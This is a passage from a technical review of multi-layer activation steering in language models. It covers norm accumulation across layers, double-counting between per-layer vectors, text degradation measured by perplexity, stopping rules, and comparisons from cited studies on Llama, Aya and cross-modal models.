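When researchers steer several layers, they usually give each layer the vector extracted there. Drift then matters less, because each vector is used only at its own layer. For the same reason, successfully steering ten layers this way does not show that one direction remains valid across all ten. Testing that would require adding the same vector at each layer.

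The injections also accumulate. If $K$ vectors of equal length all reach the end unchanged, and the average cosine similarity between them is $c$, the length of their sum is

$$\sqrt{K + K(K-1)\,c}$$

times the length of one. In Llama 3, the vectors from layers 13 to 19 had an average cosine of 0.65. Three such vectors add up to 2.6 times the length of one, compared with 1.7 times if they were perpendicular. Dividing the strength by $\sqrt{K}$, as Nelwan and Wicaksono did in half of their tests, keeps the total constant only for perpendicular vectors. For these three, the total would still be about 1.5 times the length of one.

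A second problem is that researchers compute the later vectors from unsteered activations. In the toy model of cheerfulness, the difference in means is (3, −1, 0) at layer 10 and (2, 1, 2) at layer 20. Adding (2, 1, 2) at layer 20 moves the average gloomy sentence exactly to the cheerful average. If the researcher also added (3, −1, 0) at layer 10 and the stream carried it forward unchanged, the sentence overshoots by that amount. The layer-20 vector already includes whatever remains of the layer-10 difference, so the two injections partly add the same difference twice. Recomputing the layer-20 vector with the first injection switched on would correct for this. Training the vectors for all layers together, as in the mathematics experiments, also adjusts them to one another.

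In the W2S results, steering at a second layer can help or hurt. On multiple-choice questions with Llama 2, steering at the two highest-ranked layers instead of one raised steerability from 1.50 to 1.75 with difference-in-means vectors, but lowered it from 2.36 to 1.19 with vectors predicted for each prompt. A plausible explanation is that two predicted vectors overshoot, because each is meant to supply the full difference for its prompt. The effect also depends on the task. On questions about truthfulness, where the score compares the probabilities of whole replies, predicted vectors worked better with two and three layers than with one.

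For most pairs of layers in the study of yes-or-no questions, the joint effect differed from the sum of the separate effects by only a few thousandths of probability. So in Llama 3, choosing the three layers that worked best alone was nearly as good as searching all 4,960 sets of three. A third layer often added little, since the best set included one of the first three layers, where steering did almost nothing, for a third of the prompts in Llama and 61 per cent of those in Aya. In Llama 3, pairs with more similar vectors also tended to gain less from being combined.

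### When too many layers are steered

Nelwan and Wicaksono tested for damage to the text by having the steered model explain its answer and measuring the explanation's perplexity, which is how unpredictable the text is to another language model. They counted a severe failure when steering raised perplexity by more than 100. Of the 942 failures, 915 involved one trait in Llama 3, the desire to create allies: 30 with three layers steered, 261 with four and 624 with five.

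All 942 failures occurred at full strength, and none occurred when the strength was divided by $\sqrt{K}$. The total dose therefore matters more than the number of layers. In the failures that the study traced, the norm of the final residual stream was no larger than usual, so the injected direction seems to have crowded out other information.

The paper's introduction attributes the collapse to prompts where the model is already almost certain to give the matching answer, but its detailed results do not fit this explanation well. For the allies trait, the better fixed set of three layers raised perplexity by an average of 180 on prompts with room to improve and by 160 on all prompts. When each prompt received its own best three layers, the rises were 88 and 39, so the prompts where the model was already almost certain contributed almost nothing.

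The fixed set still made the model answer some of these prompts wrongly. Where the model already gave a correct "No" a probability of at least 99 per cent, the set lowered that probability by 15 percentage points on average and reversed 12 per cent of the answers. It reversed 15 to 50 per cent in the groups of prompts where the model was less sure of a correct "No".

A stopping rule reduces the damage by adding the predicted layers one at a time, usually stopping when another layer raises the probability of the intended answer by less than a tenth of a percentage point. In Llama 3, it stopped after 2.6 layers on average and cut the mean rise in perplexity from 9.4 to 5.6, while keeping almost all of the gain from three layers.

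### Single layers, ranges and all layers

Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, steered eight concepts, such as happy or sad and clean or dirty, in three models that generate both text and images. In each model they compared steering at single layers a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, at a range of neighbouring layers around each of these, and at all layers at once. The ranges were four layers wide in the models with 28 and 36 layers, and eight wide in the model with 64.

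Steering a range of layers had a stronger effect than steering a single layer, but the ranges also received more injections. Zeng and colleagues gave every layer its own vector of length 1 and used the same strengths for single layers, ranges and all layers, so at a given strength a range of four layers received four injections of the size that a single layer received. They chose the strengths so that the largest ones just broke the output when they steered the middle range. A single layer might have needed larger strengths to reach its best result, and steering all layers might have needed smaller ones. The comparison therefore can't show whether spreading a fixed total strength over several layers helps.

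The best range also depended on where the vector came from. When Zeng and colleagues steered images, vectors extracted from text performed best relative to vectors extracted from images at the middle range in all three models. Vectors extracted from images transferred best to text at the early range in one model and at the late range in the other two.

*TopoSteer* also tested two and three layers at once, and *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) steers five neighbouring layers. Because the effect is spread across neighbours, the second paper measures each layer's effect separately and picks the block of five with the largest total. These effects are averaged over many transcripts, so some transcripts may respond at only some of the five layers.

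The yes-or-no experiments do compare two strengths for steering all 32 layers. At full strength, steering every layer of Llama 3 lowered the probability of the matching answer by 12 to 32 points, depending on the trait, and often destroyed the text. Dividing the strength by $\sqrt{32}$ raised the probability by 8 to 12 points instead. In Aya, steering every layer changed the average probability by little more than a point at either strength, and the text stayed fluent. Yet steering three well-chosen layers of Aya raised the probability for conscientiousness by 12.6 points. Excessive strength can't explain why steering every layer of Aya had so little effect, so the vectors at the other layers probably counteracted the useful ones.
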